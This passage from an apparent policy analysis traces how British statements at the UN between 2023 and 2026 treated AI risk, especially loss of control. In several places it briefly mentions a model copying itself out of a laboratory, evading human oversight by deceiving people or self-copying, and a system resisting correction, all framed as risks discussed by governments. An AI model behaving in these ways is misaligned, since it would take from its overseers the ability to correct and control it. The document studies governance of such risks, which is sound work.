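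The Netherlands and South Korea led the work on the third text, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), and Britain was among its 22 original sponsors. In this text governments did write about control. They wanted states to adopt safeguards, including measures on human judgement and control when armed forces use AI. They meant control in the narrow sense of whether a person decides on an attack, as six Council members had in July 2023. Governments also listed the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of AI weapons to armed groups. In the preamble they noted the Security Council meeting that Cleverly had chaired.

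The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft resolution by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December, the date given in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024). Governments also voted separately on the paragraph about human control, which passed by 143 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a list by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives these figures. It includes explanations of vote from eight countries but not from Britain, which means little because the Assembly's rules do not let sponsors explain their votes on their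 own proposals.

The resolutions are weak evidence of what Britain thought about loss of control. A government may sponsor a text that others drafted, and a resolution on poverty would be unlikely to say much about runaway AI. But the three texts together left a gap. They treated civilian AI mainly as a development issue and military AI as an issue of warfare. If a general-purpose model copied itself out of a company's laboratory, the civilian texts would apply, and in those texts governments had agreed on little more than testing and sharing information.

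### British statements before and after the election

British diplomats had begun to concentrate on other risks within weeks of Bletchley. In December 2023, Woodifield spoke for Britain at an informal Council meeting on AI organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates. In his statement, *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, he accurately recalled that disinformation had been "a common concern" when Britain brought AI to the Council in July. The December meeting was itself about disinformation.

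The UK government's statement to the Human Rights Council, published on 2 July 2024, two days before the election, was about human rights law and the Compact. The British delegate also mentioned a 2023 meeting that Britain hosted at Wilton Park, a Foreign Office conference centre. Participants had recommended that governments, businesses and campaigners map the specific human rights risks of new technologies and decide which to tackle first. This approach is sensible for harms that people can already observe, but it would probably miss loss of control, which had not happened and which few people would consider a human rights problem.

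Two months later Labour was in power, but the message in Geneva was much the same. In *Presidential discussion on new technologies, AI and the digital divide*, Manley (2024), Britain's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke about human rights, the digital divide and the UN's development goals. He said governments were struggling to regulate "a technology that develops exponentially", and he wanted the Compact to strengthen the UN human rights office's ability to advise governments and their partners. Unlike the July delegate, he mentioned the AI Safety Summit. He was proud of Britain's part in it and said Britain had passed its "mantle" to South Korea and France, but he did not describe the dangers the summit had been about.

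Keir Starmer, the new Prime Minister, and David Lammy, his Foreign Secretary, both went to New York in late September for the General Assembly's high-level week, but neither seems to have stood out on AI risk as Dowden had a year earlier. Just Security, an American law and policy website, published a survey of what leaders said about AI that week, with a section on existential threats. It quoted Guterres, who called AI and the climate crisis two existential threats, and Joe Biden, who warned of "profound risks". It also quoted Gabriel Boric, Chile's president, who recalled Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm humanity. It did not quote any British minister on AI. The article covered only a selection of speeches, so Starmer and Lammy may still have raised the subject.

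### The Security Council statement of December 2024

Britain held the Council presidency again in November 2024 and did not call a formal meeting on AI. The United States called one the next month. Antony Blinken, the American Secretary of State, chaired it on 19 December, and James Kariuki, still Britain's deputy ambassador, spoke for the United Kingdom.

Kariuki's statement, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, was about as long as Cleverly's in July 2023. He thanked the United States for its "international leadership" on AI governance and praised its General Assembly resolution. He recalled that Britain had convened the Council's first meeting on AI, and listed signs of progress since then, including the Compact, the Chinese-led resolution and the "UK-initiated AI Summit series". He left out the word "safety", which had been in the name of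 the Bletchley summit.

Kariuki also noted that two Nobel Prizes had gone to British scientists for work on AI. He meant Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, but he did not mention their warnings about AI. Both had signed the statement on extinction that Dowden read to the General Assembly, and Hassabis had been on Britain's original list of speakers for the July 2023 meeting.

He dealt with risks to peace in a single sentence, saying that AI "could escalate conflicts and cause harm". He spent much longer on the benefits:

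- AI could help governments make better decisions, give earlier warning of crises and plan for emergencies.
- Peacekeepers could use it to collect and analyse data and to understand what was happening around them. Britain was writing a paper on this at the request of the UN's peace operations department.
- It could give people better access to information and help doctors interpret medical data, so that they could diagnose illness earlier.
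- Britain had given £58 million for responsible AI research laboratories in six African countries and planned more for 2025.

Britain had become more practical in two respects. The money partly addressed the complaint about unequal access to AI that Nigeria's communications minister and others had made in 2023. The peacekeeping paper was also useful, and closer to the Council's daily work than anything Cleverly had promised.

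The British message had become much vaguer about danger. Kariuki did not mention loss of control or the two kinds of misuse that Cleverly had warned about, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction. He did refer to risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which he linked to the Council of Europe's AI convention. Britain was one of the first to sign that convention, a binding treaty about AI's effects on rights, but its commitments on frontier AI remained voluntary.

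Near the end of his 2023 speech, Cleverly urged governments to seize AI's opportunities and grasp its challenges "decisively" and "optimistically". Kariuki closed with almost the same sentence, including its reference to international peace and security, but omitted Cleverly's final phrase about "global unity on essential principles". Somebody in the Foreign Office had presumably consulted the earlier speech, so Kariuki's failure to mention weapons and disinformation was probably deliberate.

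### Why Britain said so little about control

The dates suggest that the change of government does not explain the change in message. Sunak's government had already co-sponsored two resolutions, joined the American ambassador's statement and spoken in the Human Rights Council without raising loss of control. Labour also remained interested in frontier AI. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, it promised to seek legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, a step Sunak's ministers had been unwilling to take.

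The subject of the December meeting might explain more, since diplomats are expected to discuss peace and security in the Security Council. But the July 2023 meeting had the same subject, and China, Mozambique and Ecuador raised loss of control or catastrophe there without anyone objecting. Kariuki also mentioned medical diagnosis, which is further from the Council's business than loss of control.

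The choice of outside speakers may have affected Britain's message. Britain had invited Yi Zeng, who warned of extinction. The United States invited Yann LeCun of Meta, who had dismissed fears of an AI takeover, and Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford University. A British warning about loss of control could have looked like a rebuke to LeCun, Blinken's guest. Kariuki called LeCun's and Li's briefings "insightful".

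Deference to the United States explains Britain's thanks to Washington better than it explains what Britain left unsaid about AI's risks. Kariuki's praise for American leadership, and Britain's willingness to let Thomas-Greenfield speak for it in March, suggest that Britain was content to follow. But American officials were raising the risks themselves. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* paraphrases Thomas-Greenfield as noting AI's "many existential challenges" when she introduced her resolution. She also said that people must govern the technology and not the reverse. Biden warned of "profound risks" in September, so Britain could have said a good deal more without embarrassing Washington.

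The best explanation is that Britain was by then dealing with frontier risk elsewhere. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In their statement, ministers also listed a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. This describes loss of control more clearly than the wording agreed at Bletchley, and Britain endorsed it two months after sponsoring a UN resolution that did not mention the problem. The AI Safety Institute was meanwhile testing models, which no UN body could do. Manley's remark about passing on the mantle also fits this explanation.

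If Britain had deliberately divided the work between the summits and the UN, Kariuki could easily have told the Council so. He mentioned the summits only in passing and did not mention the institute, although most Council members had no other reason to know what the summits or the institute had found about loss of control. It seems more likely that nobody in London decided to divide the work, and that the mission in New York had less need to raise the subject once the Bletchley summit was over.

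The change also looks smaller if Cleverly is the starting point, because he never mentioned loss of control. Dowden's speech was the exception among British statements at the UN, and he gave it six weeks before a summit he was trying to promote.

### British policy since February 2025

In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The same month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, calls this a "sharp turn" that brought Britain into line with new American priorities. She defines AI security as protection against external threats and malicious actors, and AI safety as covering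 every kind of risk, intended or not. Loss of control can happen without an attacker, so by her definitions it is a safety risk, and an institute that studied only security would have little reason to work on it.

Rachovitsa makes a good case that the vocabulary changed. The institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material, and Britain and the United States proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, which the other members rejected. But she probably goes too far in concluding that the institute now deals only with security, since it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Britain also did not always follow the United States. Rachovitsa notes that it helped to lead two joint testing exercises, at least one of which the Americans skipped. British officials said they refused to sign the Paris statement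 because it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, whereas the Trump administration was more concerned about excessive regulation.

Later that year Britain gave the UN its most detailed account of how AI might behave in unintended ways. The military AI resolution had asked governments for their views, and Britain submitted *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*. Officials warned that fragile or immature systems could cause accidents or escalation, and that people often cannot tell why an AI system has produced a particular result. In a crisis, AI might leave commanders very little time to decide, an adversary might misread a system's unpredictable behaviour as a deliberate act, and operators might trust the system too much to question it.

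Cleverly had given strategic stability one sentence, but the paper explained how AI could make a war more likely. It proposed remedies including new communication channels between states, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements. Officials also promised that people would always keep political control of British nuclear weapons. On peacekeeping, the paper described Ministry of Defence research into uses such as flying drones over dangerous areas and improving the delivery of aid. It recalled the Bletchley Declaration with pride, but the risks it described were malfunctions and misunderstandings in war, and it did not consider a system that resists correction.

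Lammy, by then Deputy Prime Minister, returned to the Security Council for its debate of 24 September 2025. His speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, sounded more like Dowden's than Kariuki's. He told members that "superintelligence is on the horizon" and that no aspect of life, war or peace would escape the technology. Kariuki had left out misuse, but Lammy raised it again in stronger terms, warning of disinformation and of new chemical and biological weapons within reach of malign actors. He also warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation.

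Lammy did not raise loss of control. He said superintelligence would be able to "operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf", which assumes that it would do what people wanted. Dowden had argued that people might not be able to control superintelligent agents. Lammy's answer to the dangers was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI and building it safely into society. That is reasonable advice about disinformation or job losses, but it would be of little help against a system that people could no longer correct. He did point the Council to research on loss of control by citing the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report as part of Britain's work, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, was one of the meeting's invited speakers.

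The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and all 193 member states were entitled to take part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes what the American and EU representatives said there but reports no British statement. Britain's position at the meeting is therefore hard to establish. It could have raised loss of control under two of the four themes, which were human oversight of AI systems and safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

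The preparations for the dialogue suggest how governments might have received such a warning. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions, in which only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN's scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, also presented its first report in Geneva. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of controlling the agents were not keeping up.
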